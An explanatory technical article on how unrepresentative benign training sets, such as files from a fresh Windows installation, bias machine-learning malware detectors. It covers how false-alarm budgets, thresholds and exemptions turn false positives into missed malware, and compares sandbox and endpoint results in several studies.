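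Windows files can also hide differences between methods, because when Microsoft's name is enough to classify nearly every file, a better method has almost no room to improve. When trained on Group A, the 4-gram and 6-gram models scored 99.6% and 99.7% on the Group A test set. When trained on Group B, the 4-gram model scored 2 to 4 points lower than the 6-gram model on the two main test sets and 14 points lower on Open Malware. Raff and colleagues think this effect may be why earlier studies found that n-gram length made little difference.

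### Can n-grams learn from program code?

The 2016 study left open whether n-grams could learn anything from a program's code. In *What Can N-Grams Learn for Malware Detection?*, Zak, Raff and Nicholas split each file into header, imports, data and code, and trained a separate 6-gram model on each part. They trained only on Group B because models trained on Windows files had learned "Microsoft vs Other".

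The code model reached 88.1% on Group B and 80.5% on Group A, so n-gram models can learn from code after all. But combining the four models worked less well than using a single model for the whole file (at best 89.8% against 92.5% on Group B). The combination should have helped if each part had contributed different information, so the researchers infer that the code mostly repeated what the model could already get from imports and headers.

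They also tried n-grams of machine instructions, which ought to be closer to what a program does. These models classified 64% to 78% of Group B correctly but failed on Group A, where the AUC was between 0.33 and 0.44, so a random malicious file from VirusShare usually scored lower than a random Windows file. Many machine instructions share a name but have different byte codes, and treating these as separate instructions raised the AUC to between 0.64 and 0.74.

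Zak and colleagues suspect that earlier successes with instruction n-grams came from Microsoft-only benign sets, but they did not test this by training on Group A. Their result does show that a detector trained on a benign set from a security company may not work elsewhere. Group B was meant to have no Microsoft files, and this gap may have contributed to the high malware scores for Windows files.

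### Negative set bias

Machine-learning researchers call the class a detector looks for "positive" and everything else "negative", so a malware detector's negative set consists of benign files. Negative set bias means that this set covers only some of the kinds of benign files the detector will encounter in use, so the detector learns to distinguish malware from only those kinds.

Any collection of malware is biased too, but benign software is harder to sample because it includes every program that is not malware, and these programs share no purpose or technique. If a benign set contains only files that come with Windows, training does not penalise a detector for classifying a tax program or a video editor as malware.

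In *Building a Benign Data Set*, a 2017 talk at the BSidesLV security conference, Brandon and Seymour described dataset bias, "especially negative set bias", as common knowledge among people who apply machine learning to malware. They proposed a standard for benign datasets and released a sample set. Raff and Nicholas credit Seymour's 2016 work with finding that models trained on Windows files classify everything not from Microsoft as malware.

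In *Detecting, Quantifying, and Mitigating Bias in Malware Datasets*, Seymour (2020) reports that models from several earlier papers were highly sensitive to changes in the data over time. Seymour also tests a training method that penalises features which work in only one data source.

### Do neural networks have the same fault?

Researchers have shown directly that linear models and decision trees learn the Microsoft shortcut from byte n-grams, readable text and header values. The evidence for neural networks is indirect, partly because researchers who knew about the problem avoided it. Raff and colleagues trained the neural networks in their header study only on Group B. They did the same with MalConv, explaining that data like Group A teaches a model to recognise "from Microsoft" instead of "benign". They had learned this from the n-gram experiment and did not repeat the test with MalConv.

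MalConv could probably take the shortcut. According to *Explaining Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning to Adversarial Malware Binaries* (2019), it bases its decisions mostly on the file header and almost ignores the code and data sections. The paper adds that MalConv may learn a spurious link between the label and the form of the header, depending on the training data. The header values in the 2017 study were enough for decision trees to learn such a link.

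In *MAL2GCN*, Kargarnovin, Sadeghzadeh and Jalili (2022) considered this risk for a different type of network, which uses a map of which functions in a program call which others. Its inputs include the text each function refers to, and they warn that a model trained on files from a fresh Windows installation might only look for the word "Microsoft". They therefore added programs from download sites, and they unpacked the installers because a model could otherwise learn to recognise common ones. They give this as a reason for their choice of data and do not compare their network with one trained on Windows files alone.

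The closest recent experiment is in *Beyond the Wrapper*, where Mohammed and Zhang (2026) trained TabNet, a neural network for tabular data, on six datasets of about 8,800 files each. Half of every dataset was packed malware, while the benign half varied in steps from entirely unpacked to entirely packed. They then built a simpler decision tree to imitate each trained network's verdicts and examined the features that mattered most in the tree.

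The researchers judged 85% to 90% of those features to be unrelated to malicious behaviour. Most were traces of packing, header details or fragments of text, and the network relied on others like them when the benign set changed. The judgement depends on how well the tree imitates the network and how the researchers interpreted each feature. *Empirical Quantification of Spurious Correlations in Malware Detection* (2025) had pointed out that earlier studies described such shortcuts without offering a way to measure them.

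Mohammed and Zhang varied packing but not the origin of the benign files, so they did not test the Microsoft shortcut. An experiment of the same design could test it by keeping the malware fixed, replacing Windows files step by step with third-party software, and evaluating each network on benign programs from a source that supplied none of the training files.

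## How false alarms turn into missed malware

A detector that treats all unfamiliar software as malware should miss very little malware. The n-gram model trained on Windows files came close to this, catching 96.9% of Open Malware. That result alone suggests that a benign set made of Windows files would cause only false alarms.

That conclusion holds only while the people who run the detector tolerate the false alarms, and they rarely can. *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints* (Nguyen, Raff and colleagues, 2021) states that production systems usually need a false positive rate of at most 0.1%, and preferably 0.001% or less. When a detector exceeds its limit, the vendor or the customer has to reduce the alarms, and the common ways to do that, such as raising the threshold or exempting folders, also let malware through.

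### How the alarm budget sets the threshold

For a threshold t, the two error rates are:

FPR(t) = P(score ≥ t | benign)

FNR(t) = P(score < t | malware)

The vertical bar means "given that the file is". Benign files affect the FNR only through the choice of the threshold t. Raising t can lower the FPR but can never lower the FNR. Kaya, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe the same trade-off in *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* for detectors that watch running programs on endpoints.

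Suppose developers accept false alarms on a share *a* of benign files, their alarm budget. They will want the lowest threshold *t* within that budget, since it catches the most malware. This threshold is the (1 − *a*) quantile of the benign scores, the value that a share 1 − *a* of benign files score below. With 10,000 benign test files and a budget of 0.1%, ten files may score at or above *t*, so *t* lies just above the eleventh-highest benign score. The 9,989 files with lower scores have no effect on *t*.

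The threshold therefore depends on the few benign files that look most like malware. These are likely to include installers, copy-protected programs and administrators' tools, few of which come with a fresh Windows installation. If the benign test files score lower than the benign files on users' machines, the threshold will be too low and the detector will raise too many false alarms in use. A small benign set also makes the threshold depend more on chance. Nguyen and colleagues consider an estimate unreliable if the number of test files multiplied by the desired FPR is below 100. By this standard, an FPR of 0.1% requires at least 100,000 files, but some studies have only one or two thousand benign files from Windows.

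Let t₁ be the threshold chosen on the test set and t₂ the one that restores the budget on deployed benign files. The increase in missed malware is:

FNR(t₂) − FNR(t₁) = P(t₁ ≤ score < t₂ | malware)

Raising a detector's threshold to reduce false alarms makes it miss malware that scores between the old and new thresholds. This malware need not resemble the benign programs that caused the alarms. For example, if the threshold is raised because an accounting program kept setting off the detector, the detector may then miss a password stealer whose score falls in that range.

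### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. The scores are totals before their final conversion to a value between 0 and 1, so they can be any number. Malware scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 4 and standard deviation 1, written N(4,1). Scores for the benign test files follow N(0,1), and the alarm budget is 0.1%.

In a normal distribution, 0.1% of values lie more than 3.09 standard deviations above the mean, so t₁ = 3.09. This threshold is 0.91 below the mean malware score, and 18% of malware files score below it, which matches the FNR the study reports at 0.1% FPR.

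Now suppose that deployed benign files score higher, following N(1.5,1). At the old threshold, 5.6% of them set off an alarm, 56 times the budget. To restore the budget, the threshold has to rise by the same 1.5 points, to 4.59. This is above the average malware score, so the detector now misses 72% of malware.

A milder case is more realistic. If only 10% of deployed benign files follow N(1.5,1) and the rest score like the test files, t₂ must satisfy:

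0.9 × P(N(0,1) ≥ t₂) + 0.1 × P(N(1.5,1) ≥ t₂) = 0.001

The solution is about 3.85, which gives an FNR of about 44%. The table applies these rates to an organisation that scans 100,000 benign and 10 malicious files a day.

| Benign files | Threshold | FPR | False alarms a day | FNR | Malware caught a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the test set | 3.09 | 0.1% | 100 | 18% | 8.2 |
| All score higher, old threshold | 3.09 | 5.6% | 5,590 | 18% | 8.2 |
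| All score higher, threshold reset | 4.59 | 0.1% | 100 | 72% | 2.8 |
| One in ten scores higher, old threshold | 3.09 | 0.65% | 649 | 18% | 8.2 |
| One in ten scores higher, threshold reset | 3.85 | 0.1% | 100 | 44% | 5.6 |

In the last row, the unfamiliar 10% of benign files cause about 95 of the 100 remaining false alarms. The other 90% cause only about five, yet the organisation now catches almost a third less malware.

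The example shows how the loss arises, but not how large it will be for a particular product. Real scores do not follow neat bell curves, and the size of the loss depends on how much malware scores just above the old threshold.

### Three meanings of the false-negative rate

It is easy to talk past one another about whether unrepresentative benign files raise the FNR, because the term can refer to three quantities:

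- The reported FNR is the share of test malware that scores below t₁. In the example it is 18%.
- The FNR in use at the old threshold is the share of malware met on endpoints that scores below t₁. It is also 18% if this malware scores like the test malware.
- The FNR after the reset is the share of that malware that scores below t₂. It is 72% or 44%, depending on how many benign files score higher.

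If only the benign files are unrepresentative, the reported FNR still holds in use at the old threshold, t₁. Resetting the threshold to t₂ raises the FNR if t₂ is higher than t₁ and some malware scores between them. A study can thus report a correct FNR that customers will never see, because it was measured at a threshold they can't use. If the FNR in use at t₁ differs from the reported one, the difference must come from the malware, which is a separate problem.

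This assumes that the trained model stays the same. Training on a wider benign set would also change the scores of malware, so the new model could miss more or less malware than the old one at the same FPR. If developers train on Windows files but set the threshold on representative benign files, they will choose t₂ from the start. The detector will then stay within its false-alarm budget in use, and the high FNR will already appear in their results.

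Even if the source of the files doesn't change, a detector's FPR in use can differ from the target. Nguyen and colleagues found that earlier malware studies either chose the threshold on the test set, which assumes knowledge of files the detector has not yet seen, or didn't explain how they chose it. When they used separate validation files instead, the detection rate at a given FPR changed by more than 30% in relative terms for some models. On SOREL-20M, they aimed for an FPR of 0.1% with a safety margin of a tenth. Their decision trees still had an FPR of 0.149% on the test files, while a neural network had 0.097%.

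### What a lower false-positive rate costs

The same tests show how much more malware a detector can miss when it is allowed fewer false alarms. *One Detector Fits All*, by Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues (2025), has comparable figures for a detector of malicious packages on PyPI, the public repository of Python software. The table gives the share of malware missed. The SOREL-20M columns use the target FPR, and the PyPI column uses the maximum FPR allowed.

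| FPR | Decision trees, SOREL-20M | Neural network, SOREL-20M | Decision trees, PyPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | – | – | 9.3% |
| 1% | 19.4% | 2.2% | 16.7% |
| 0.1% | 47.4% | 5.6% | 57.4% |
| 0.01% | 77.0% | 9.8% | – |
| 0.001% | 90.1% | 19.8% | – |

None of these detectors was trained with only operating-system files as its benign set, so the figures do not measure the effect of such a set, but they can give a rough idea of how much malware it might cause a detector to miss. Suppose that, at every high threshold, deployed benign files cause ten times as many false alarms as the test files. To keep the false-alarm rate at 0.1% in use, a vendor would need the threshold that gave 0.01% in the test. The decision trees would then miss 77% of malware instead of 47%, and the neural network 10% instead of 6%. The same mismatch could therefore cause a much larger increase in missed malware for one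 detector than for another.

PyPI's maintainers have about 20 minutes a week to review alerts, at roughly a minute each, so their alarm budget is about 20 alerts a week. Montaruli and colleagues ran their detector on about 92,000 package releases over 37 days, 216 of them malicious. At the 1% setting, it caught 180 of these and raised 781 false alarms, which would take almost two and a half hours a week to review. At the 0.1% setting, review would take about 15 minutes a week, but the detector caught only 92. Staying within the maintainers' time would therefore mean missing 88 more malicious packages. These packages contain source code rather than PE files, but the same trade-off applies to PE malware detectors.

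### Why antivirus vendors limit false alarms

Independent testing gives antivirus vendors one commercial reason to accept some missed malware in return for fewer false alarms. For its *Malware Protection Test* (2026), AV-Comparatives tested 20 consumer products on 10,000 malicious files and a set of clean ones. F-Secure and TotalAV missed the fewest malicious files, two each, but each raised 19 false alarms and received the second-highest award. Microsoft's product missed seven malicious files, raised three false alarms and received the highest award. Eight of the 20 products received a lower award because of false alarms. AV-Comparatives also adjusted awards for false alarms in its *Consumer Real-World Protection Test February-May 2026* (2026).

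AV-Comparatives tolerates ten false alarms before it lowers an award. Its *Details of False Alarms* (2026), which lists every false alarm in the March test, explains that a high malware score is "effortless" for a vendor willing to accept false positives. It adds that a single customer report can create a lot of engineering and support work, and that a false alarm sometimes destroys data or makes a system unavailable.

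One comparison in these results looks like an example of this trade-off. Fortect uses the same Avira detection engine as F-Secure and TotalAV, but it raised ten false alarms, just within the tolerance, and missed five malicious files instead of two. All ten programs it wrongly flagged were also among the 19 flagged by the other two products. A higher threshold would produce this pattern, but so could a larger allowlist or other differences in settings, and the three extra misses in 10,000 files may be due to chance.

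A better detector can raise fewer false alarms and also miss less malware. Kaspersky had the fewest false alarms, two, and missed three malicious files, while Panda had the most, 54, and missed 83. But for any given detector, the vendor can usually lower one rate only by raising the other.

None of these sources follows a single detector from a benign set of Windows files, through complaints about false alarms, to a higher threshold and a measured rise in missed malware. The sources support the individual steps, and each step is ordinary practice, but the full sequence is an inference.

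### When a higher threshold is not enough

A higher threshold may be useless if some benign programs score as high as the most obvious malware. *Getting Passive Aggressive About False Positives* (Raff, Filar and Holt, 2020) describes such a case from a commercial detector for macros, the small programs inside Microsoft Office documents. After its release, the detector repeatedly flagged 58 harmless files, most of them from two financial tools that customers considered critical to their business. New versions of the model made the same mistakes. These files scored from near 0% to near 100%, so a threshold high enough to pass them all would have passed almost every malicious file too.

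Customers can instead exempt files from scanning. The narrowest method is an allowlist of file hashes, which barely reduces detection because each hash matches only one file. This works for programs that rarely change, but an Office document gets a new hash every time someone edits it, and a .NET library compiled on one computer may have a hash that no vendor has seen.

Customers may then exempt a whole folder, process or publisher. If such exemptions cover a share e of the malware that the detector would otherwise catch, the FNR becomes:

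1 − (1 − FNR) × (1 − e)

With a false-negative rate of 18% and exemptions that cover 5% of the malware it would otherwise catch, the detector misses about 22% of all malware. It can miss more if attackers find out which folders are exempt.

Microsoft has withdrawn some exemptions from antivirus scanning that it used to recommend for Exchange mail servers, warning that they may prevent the detection of backdoors and of web shells, small programs that let an attacker control a web server. One exemption covered the folder for temporary ASP.NET files, where Windows web servers put the libraries they compile for individual pages. The exemptions were meant to keep the servers stable rather than to suppress false alarms, but exemptions made for either reason can hide malware.

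Raff, Filar and Holt propose a more targeted correction. Their detector turns a file into a list of numbers x and multiplies it by a list of weights w to get a score, which is positive for malware. When a customer reports a false alarm, the software changes the weights by the smallest amount that gives this file a score of −1:

new w = w − x × (1 + w·x) / ‖x‖²

Here w·x is the old score and ‖x‖² is the sum of the squares of the numbers in x. Similar files also get lower scores, so one report can prevent many false alarms. On the production files, the method cut false alarms by a factor of 23 on average, and the researchers report no loss of accuracy. But if a customer mistakenly reported real malware as a false alarm, the detector would learn to pass similar malware. The software therefore estimates each change's effect on a summary of the training data and can reject harmful changes.

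### Ignored alerts and abandoned detectors

If nobody reduces the false alarms, staff may stop investigating alerts. A correct alert that no one acts on has the same result as a miss, unless the product blocks the file automatically. If staff act on a share r of correct alerts, the effective FNR is 1 − r × (1 − FNR).

In the worked example, the old threshold produces 5,590 false alarms and about eight correct ones a day when all benign files score higher. A team that can check 100 alerts a day, chosen at random, will find a malicious file about once a week, so the effective FNR is 98.5%. Raising the threshold is the right choice for this team because it would then catch almost three malicious files a day, even with an FNR of 72%. Checking the highest-scoring alerts first at the old threshold would work nearly as well, but that amounts to raising the threshold.

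Repeated false alarms can also make a correct one look harmless. By March 2023, attackers had placed malware in a desktop phone application from 3CX, a company with more than 600,000 business customers. Antivirus vendors were detecting related activity as early as 22 March, according to NCSC Ireland's *3CX Supply Chain Compromise*. *3CX knew its app was flagged as malicious, but took no action* (Dissent, 2023) quotes a report that the support team knew about the alerts for a week before it acted. According to Vumetric's *3CX thought supply chain attack was a false positive* (2023), the chief executive explained that the company had checked the application on VirusTotal, found no detections and dismissed an alert from the security firm SentinelOne as a false positive, which was "not unusual for VoIP apps" (programs for internet telephony).

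SentinelOne's detector was right in this case. The failure came from an expectation that alerts on such programs are usually wrong, and nothing suggests that the detector's benign set was to blame. Customers could have made the same mistake permanent by exempting the program, and Elastic Security Labs' *Elastic users protected from SUDDENICON's supply chain attack* warned against adding certain alerts about 3CX to exception lists.

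Some organisations stop using the detector, which raises its FNR to 100%, though other defences may still catch some of the malware. Montaruli and colleagues recount that PyPI introduced malware scanning in 2020 and dropped it two years later because of the number of false positives. *Bad Snakes* reports interviews with PyPI's administrators, who considered even an FPR of 0.01% too high, and a test of existing scanners, which had FPRs between 15% and 97%. Stricter settings reduced the false alarms, but the scanners then detected too little malware to be useful. More recently, *Cutting the Gordian Knot*, by Guo, Liu and colleagues, put the FPR of existing PyPI tools at 15% to 30%.

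### When the mismatch does no harm

A mismatch leaves the FNR unchanged if nobody weakens the detector in response to the extra alarms. A small security team with few files to check may accept the extra alarms. The FNR also stays the same if the missing benign programs score low. A benign set could lack thousands of text editors and games without affecting the threshold, as long as these programs rarely score near it.

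Raising the threshold can cause almost no additional missed malware. If malware scores in the worked example followed N(8,1), almost none would fall between 3.09 and 4.59, and the FNR after the reset would be 0.03%.

Benign files in deployment can also be easier to classify than the test files, and resetting the threshold then lowers the FNR. Montaruli and colleagues ran their detector on 1,596 releases of packages that a large software company used. The threshold that produced 10% false alarms on PyPI flagged only 46 of these releases (2.9%), and the threshold that produced 30% flagged 130 (8.1%). The company could therefore use the 30% threshold and keep its false alarms below 10%. On the PyPI data, this change would reduce the FNR from 9.3% to 3.7%. The company's own FNR is unknown because there were no attacks on its packages during the test.

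*SLIFER* (2024) also lowered a threshold, by half, for decision trees trained on EMBER features. It combines these with other detectors, including MalConv. The best thresholds on its own data differed substantially from those that had given an FPR of 1% on the detectors' original datasets. However, the researchers sought the best balance between missed malware and false alarms, not a fixed FPR.

### Expected misses across several deployments

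A vendor usually sells one detector to many customers, whose benign files differ. The expected FNR across their sites is a weighted average:

expected FNR = w₁ × FNR₁ + w₂ × FNR₂ + …

The weights add up to 1. If each weight is a site's share of all the malware that arrives, the result is the share of all malware that gets through. Equal weights give the rate at an average site, which can be quite different if a few sites receive most of the malware.

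Two invented sites have the scores from the worked example. An office has 90% of the benign files and receives 90% of the malware, and a software company has the remaining 10% of each. The office's benign files score like those in the test set, while the scores of the company's benign files follow N(1.5,1). If each site sets its own threshold for an FPR of 0.1%, the office misses 18% of its malware and the company misses 72%. The expected FNR across both sites is 0.9 × 18% + 0.1 × 72%, or about 24%. If the company switches its detector off instead, the expected FNR rises to about 26%.

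A single threshold for both sites does much worse. To keep the overall FPR at 0.1%, the vendor needs a threshold of 3.85, at which both sites miss 44% of their malware. The office has an FPR of only 0.006%, but it detects less malware because the threshold has to allow for programs it does not have. The company still has an FPR of almost 1%. Raff, Filar and Holt consider the need to satisfy all customers with one global system a basic cause of false alarms in practice.

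Mismatches in opposite directions do not necessarily cancel out. Suppose two sites receive equal amounts of malware. At the first, benign files score 1.5 points higher than in the test, and at the second, 1.5 points lower. If each site sets its own threshold, the first misses 72% of its malware and the second 0.8%. The average is 36%, twice the 18% missed in the test, because the first site's detection rate falls by 54 percentage points, while the second's can rise by at most 18. The effect reverses if the detector already misses most malware at the test threshold, since there is more detection to gain than to lose.

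## Which files are left for the detector to judge

The calculations so far apply to a computer on which one detector judges every file. Most antivirus products run a series of checks, starting with those that need the least computation, and stop once a check gives a clear result. A detector late in the series judges only the files that earlier checks left undecided. Few of these are operating-system files, because vendors already know most operating-system files. A benign set of Windows files therefore resembles the input of such a detector even less than it resembles the software on an ordinary computer.

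### How a product sorts files

Kaya and colleagues reconstructed a typical series of checks from the public documentation of several vendors. Blocklists and signatures come first because they are rarely wrong about the files they match, and static machine-learning models follow. The product blocks files that these checks classify as malicious and lets benign ones run. If the checks are inconclusive, the file can still run and a behavioural detector then analyses what it does, so malware that reaches this detector is already active on the computer.

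Kaspersky's *Machine Learning for Malware Detection* describes a similar division within static detection. The product calculates a few features that take little computation and uses them to assign each file to a bucket of similar files. If the bucket held only malware in training, the product reports malware. If it held only benign files, scanning stops. If it held both, the product usually runs a slower analysis with a classifier trained for that bucket. Kaspersky leaves some mixed buckets to other methods because they contain so many popular benign programs that the risk of false alarms is too high. It trains each classifier on malware from one bucket but on benign files from all of them, so the benign training files are more varied than the files the classifier will judge.

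Microsoft Defender uses small models on the computer to pick out suspicious files and sends a description of each to about 30 larger models in the cloud, according to Microsoft's *How artificial intelligence stopped an Emotet outbreak* (2018). The service combines their results with reputation data and allowlist rules. In the rare cases that remain unclear, neural networks examine the whole file, which can take minutes. Because the allowlist works alongside the cloud models, a known file may still get a high score, but the allowlist can prevent the alarm.

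Some pipelines remove only malware. *SLIFER* applies about 2,700 signature rules, then MalConv, then decision trees, and finally a model that analyses the program's behaviour in an emulator. A file skips the later stages only if an earlier one flags it, so the emulator has to process every benign file that caused no earlier alarm. Files that ship with Windows would therefore belong in a test of that last stage, although few of them would reach it in a product with a good allowlist.

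An allowlist usually covers individual files rather than everything a company publishes. Symantec warns software developers that a new version of a known program may contain unknown files, which can cause false alarms. Symantec's reputation check can flag legitimate installers even from trusted vendors, according to Broadcom's *Endpoint Protection detects known good applications as WS.Reputation.1*. A trusted company's older files may therefore be cleared at the first check while a new update goes on to later ones.

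### What the sorting does to the error rates

The early checks reduce the number of benign files that a late detector can flag by mistake. If they raise no false alarms themselves, the product's overall FPR is:

overall FPR = share of benign files left undecided × FPR on those files

Suppose an organisation scans 100,000 benign files a day and the early checks clear 98,000 of them. A detector with an FPR of 5% on the remaining 2,000 raises 100 false alarms, which is 0.1% of all benign files. A detector that runs after the early checks can therefore have a much higher FPR than one that judges every file, yet raise the same number of false alarms. But if its developers measured an FPR of 0.1% on Windows files and applied that rate to the 2,000, they would expect two false alarms a day instead of 100. These numbers are invented, but the same mistake is possible whenever the test files are easier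 to classify than the undecided ones.

Missed malware also has to be counted across the whole series of checks, because a product can miss a much smaller share of malware than its last stage does. Kaya and colleagues give the example of static checks that catch 95% of malware and a behavioural detector that catches 80% of the rest, for a total of 99%. If the behavioural detector caught only half of the rest, the total would still be 97.5%.

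The early checks can also miss malware. If a malicious file falls into one of Kaspersky's benign-only buckets, the scanner does not examine it further, so lowering the threshold in the later classifiers would not catch it.

### Sandboxes compared with real computers

Researchers seldom have data on the files that early checks fail to classify. Kaya and colleagues used such data, which Avllazagaj and colleagues had collected for an earlier study. The data consist of about a million traces, or records of a program's actions, from 26,000 programs. An antivirus vendor's customers in more than 100 countries ran these programs between January and July 2018, and the vendor's product recorded a program only if the earlier checks had failed to classify it. About 900 of the programs were malicious.

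For comparison, the team collected sandbox traces of about 110,000 malicious and 40,000 benign programs from the same period, using file lists from public datasets such as EMBER and SOREL-20M. The traces came from two commercial sandboxes, Tencent's and VirusTotal's. The team reduced all traces to the same types of event, such as the creation of files, processes and registry keys (entries in the Windows settings database). They trained on programs first seen before April 2018 and tested on later ones.

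Of the three kinds of neural network tested, the simplest did best on endpoints. It counts pairs of neighbouring words in a trace, such as a folder name followed by a file name. The table shows its results.

| Training traces | Test traces | TPR at 1% FPR | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent sandbox | Tencent sandbox | 93.2% | 99.0% |
| Tencent sandbox | Tencent sandbox, malware families in endpoint proportions | 63.2% | 94.2% |
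| Tencent sandbox | VirusTotal sandbox | 63.5% | 92.9% |
| Tencent sandbox | Endpoints | 16.7% | 78.4% |
| Endpoints | Endpoints | 49.5% | 87.5% |

A detector that catches about 95% of malware in the usual sandbox test catches about 17% on real computers (endpoints), or 49% if its training data also come from endpoints. These endpoint figures are slightly too high, because the team selected the 20 best versions of each model by their results on the endpoint test files. When they selected by results on the Tencent sandbox instead, the models caught 95.0% of malware there and 11.2% on endpoints. The endpoint test set has about 400 malicious programs, so one percentage point corresponds to about four programs.

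The experiment shows that even a varied benign set can be a poor substitute for the files a late detector receives. None of these models used a benign set of Windows files alone, so the experiment does not measure how much worse such a set would be.

### Harder malware

The 63.2% in the second row of the table comes from a change to the malware alone. Kaya and colleagues kept the sandbox-trained model and the benign test files but resampled the malicious test files to match the mix of families on endpoints, and the TPR fell by 30 percentage points. This drop does not measure the effect of the difficult benign files that reach an endpoint detector.

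Much of the drop comes from malware whose antivirus labels don't match any known family. This group made up 23.8% of the malware on endpoints but 4.8% in the sandbox test set, and the sandbox-trained model caught only 38.4% of it even in the sandbox. With this group excluded from both tests, the detection rate still fell from 95.6% in the sandbox to 72.1% on endpoints, so malware from known families was also harder to detect on endpoints.

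The correction is rough because some malware families common on endpoints were almost absent from the sandbox data. The largest of these, Chindo, made up 9.0% of endpoint malware but less than 0.05% of the sandbox test malware. At most about 15 of the 31,000 sandbox files could represent it, so the correction would count each of their scores many times.

### Defender updates as difficult benign files

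Microsoft was the most common publisher of benign programs in the endpoint test set, with 7.8%, but 98% of its files had names starting with AM_Delta, which identifies them as Windows Defender updates. Of about 8,100 benign test programs, some 620 were Defender updates and only about a dozen were other files signed by Microsoft. A few more Windows files could be among the unsigned programs, which make up just under 30% of the benign set. The test set contains only files that the vendor's earlier checks could not classify, and ordinary Windows files had evidently almost disappeared by that stage.

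Each Defender update is a new file, which may be why an allowlist of individual files did not cover the updates. Updates also make sensitive changes to the computer, as malware often does. The model trained on endpoint traces gave them an average score of 37%, almost two and a half times the average for all benign traces. When Defender updates were the only benign files in the test, the model's AUC fell from 87.5% to 62.6%, which means that an update scored higher than a malicious program in more than a third of random pairs.

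A file from a trusted publisher can therefore be harder to classify than most software from unknown companies. Adding more Microsoft files to a benign set would not necessarily cover this case, because a fresh Windows installation contains few or none of these updates. The sandbox test set had more than 16,000 benign programs but only two of these updates.

Google and Mozilla together signed 8.4% of the benign programs in the sandbox test set but 0.3% of those on endpoints, where Tencent, Qihoo and Zoho were more common. Popular browsers are presumably among the easiest programs for a vendor to recognise early.

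### Different recording conditions

A benign set can contain the right programs and still misrepresent what they do. When people used the launcher for Roblox, a games platform, it either downloaded game files or started a game. The VirusTotal sandbox recorded only a download. The Tencent sandbox recorded only the creation of a log file, probably because the launcher could not reach the internet. A model trained on recordings from either sandbox has no example of the launcher starting a game.

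Sandboxes also introduce spurious features. Spotify appeared in the traces of 3% of the programs in the VirusTotal sandbox, all of them malicious. The operator had probably installed Spotify to make the sandbox look like an ordinary computer, and malware that infects other programs then attached itself to Spotify. On endpoints, Spotify appeared in 0.2% of cases, none of them malicious. Trace length also misled the models. Some malware stops early when it detects a sandbox, so very short traces usually came from malware in the sandbox, but not on endpoints.

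The TPR fell from 93.2% to 63.5% when the traces came from a different sandbox, although the two test sets also contained somewhat different programs. The team then used a method that rejects traces unlike those in the training data and set it to reject 10% of traces from the Tencent sandbox. It rejected 39% of benign endpoint traces and 37% of benign traces from the VirusTotal sandbox. Because these two rates are similar, much of the increase over 10% may come from how the traces were recorded rather than from which programs people run.

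### Doubtful labels

Programs that reach the last stage are also harder to label. Kaya and colleagues called a program borderline if between 1 and 19 antivirus products flagged it. Borderline programs made up 27.7% of the endpoint test set and 15.9% of the sandbox test set. When the team left them out, as many studies do, the TPR of the endpoint-trained model rose from 49.5% to 66.9%. The excluded programs included both benign files and malware, because the team labeled a program malicious if more than five products flagged it, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the benign files.

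Roblox shows how such labels can cause false alarms. Six of the 19 Roblox programs in the endpoint training set were labeled malware because more than five products had flagged them, but none of the 29 in the test set were. The model gave the Roblox test traces an average score of 40%, slightly higher than the average for the Defender updates.

The team considers the overall effect of label noise minimal because older and newer labels agreed for 97% of the endpoint training programs. However, only about 500 of the 17,000 programs were malicious, which is about 3%, roughly the same share as had conflicting labels. Even a small number of wrong labels could therefore change the malicious class considerably.

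### What the remedies achieved

For training on endpoints, Kaya and colleagues replaced the labels 0 and 1 with values in between. If d products flag a program, its label becomes:

min((d / 20)^0.75, 1)

A program with six detections gets a label of about 0.41 instead of 1, so the model is penalized less for classifying it as benign. Labeling this way raised the TPR from 49.5% to 50.6%. When training on sandbox traces, matching the mix of malware families to that on endpoints raised the TPR from 16.7% to 20.0%. Giving every family equal weight made the result slightly worse.

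They then added a training penalty for representing two traces of the same program very differently, to make the model rely less on features of a particular computer or sandbox. With this penalty, the TPR reached 21.6% for sandbox training and 51.8% for endpoint training. The total gain for endpoint training is about nine more detections among the 400 malicious test programs, which could be partly due to chance.

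None of these methods changed the mix of benign programs in the training set, so their small gains do not show how much a better benign set would help.

### How much of the gap comes from benign files

The study answers this only in part. The test with Defender updates changed only the benign programs, but it covered a single group of them. No test replaced the sandbox mix of benign programs with the endpoint mix. TPR differs by about 44 points between the sandbox test and the endpoint-trained model, and changing the mix of malware families accounts for 30 of them. The other 14 must reflect the combined effect of harder benign files, behaviour that varies from one computer to another, wrong labels and a much smaller training set.

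The size of the training set probably matters. In a separate experiment, models trained on a quarter, a half and all of the endpoint data reached TPRs of 35%, 41% and 46%, so more data would probably still have helped. But 14 points isn't a strict upper limit on the effect of the benign files, which could be larger or smaller with different malware.

The AUC allows a more specific estimate for the Defender updates. Each group of benign programs affects it in proportion to its size, and the updates made up about 7.6% of the benign programs. If x is the AUC without them, then:

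0.076 × 62.6% + 0.924 × x = 87.5%

This gives x ≈ 89.6%, so the updates lowered the AUC by about two points. The total gap to the sandbox result of 99.0% is 11.5 points.

The 620 updates could have a larger effect on the TPR, because the highest-scoring benign files determine the threshold. At an FPR of 1%, only about 81 of the 8,100 benign programs may score above it, and a fraction of the updates could account for all of them. The study does not report how widely the updates' scores were spread around their average of 37%, so it is unclear whether they did. A fuller test would keep the model and the malware fixed and change the benign programs in steps from the sandbox mix to the endpoint mix.

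The results are also limited to one vendor's customers in 2018, and which programs were left undecided depended on how good that vendor's early checks were. The researchers did not have the program files, so they could not test static detectors on the same programs. Static models usually run earlier in the series of checks and may receive an easier mix of files.

### Recent systems on easy and difficult files

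Tests on general collections remain common. *Trident* (Saul, Chia and colleagues, 2026) combined decision trees, a large language model that reads sandbox reports, and detection rules written by the same model. On BODMAS, the system caught 96.4% of malware with an FPR of 0.03%. Sandbox reports existed for 87% of the malicious files in that dataset but only 53% of the benign ones, so the benign test files were already a selected subset. Because a sandbox run can take five minutes or more, the researchers expect a product to handle easy files by other means. Trident would then receive a harder mix of files than it did in the test.

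Their rules also depend on the benign set, because the team kept only rules that matched none of its programs. The language model flagged one harmless, validly signed program partly because it changed the computer's internet proxy settings. The team discarded a rule based on this behaviour because it matched 158 of 7,006 benign training programs. If none of those programs had changed proxy settings, the team would have kept the rule.

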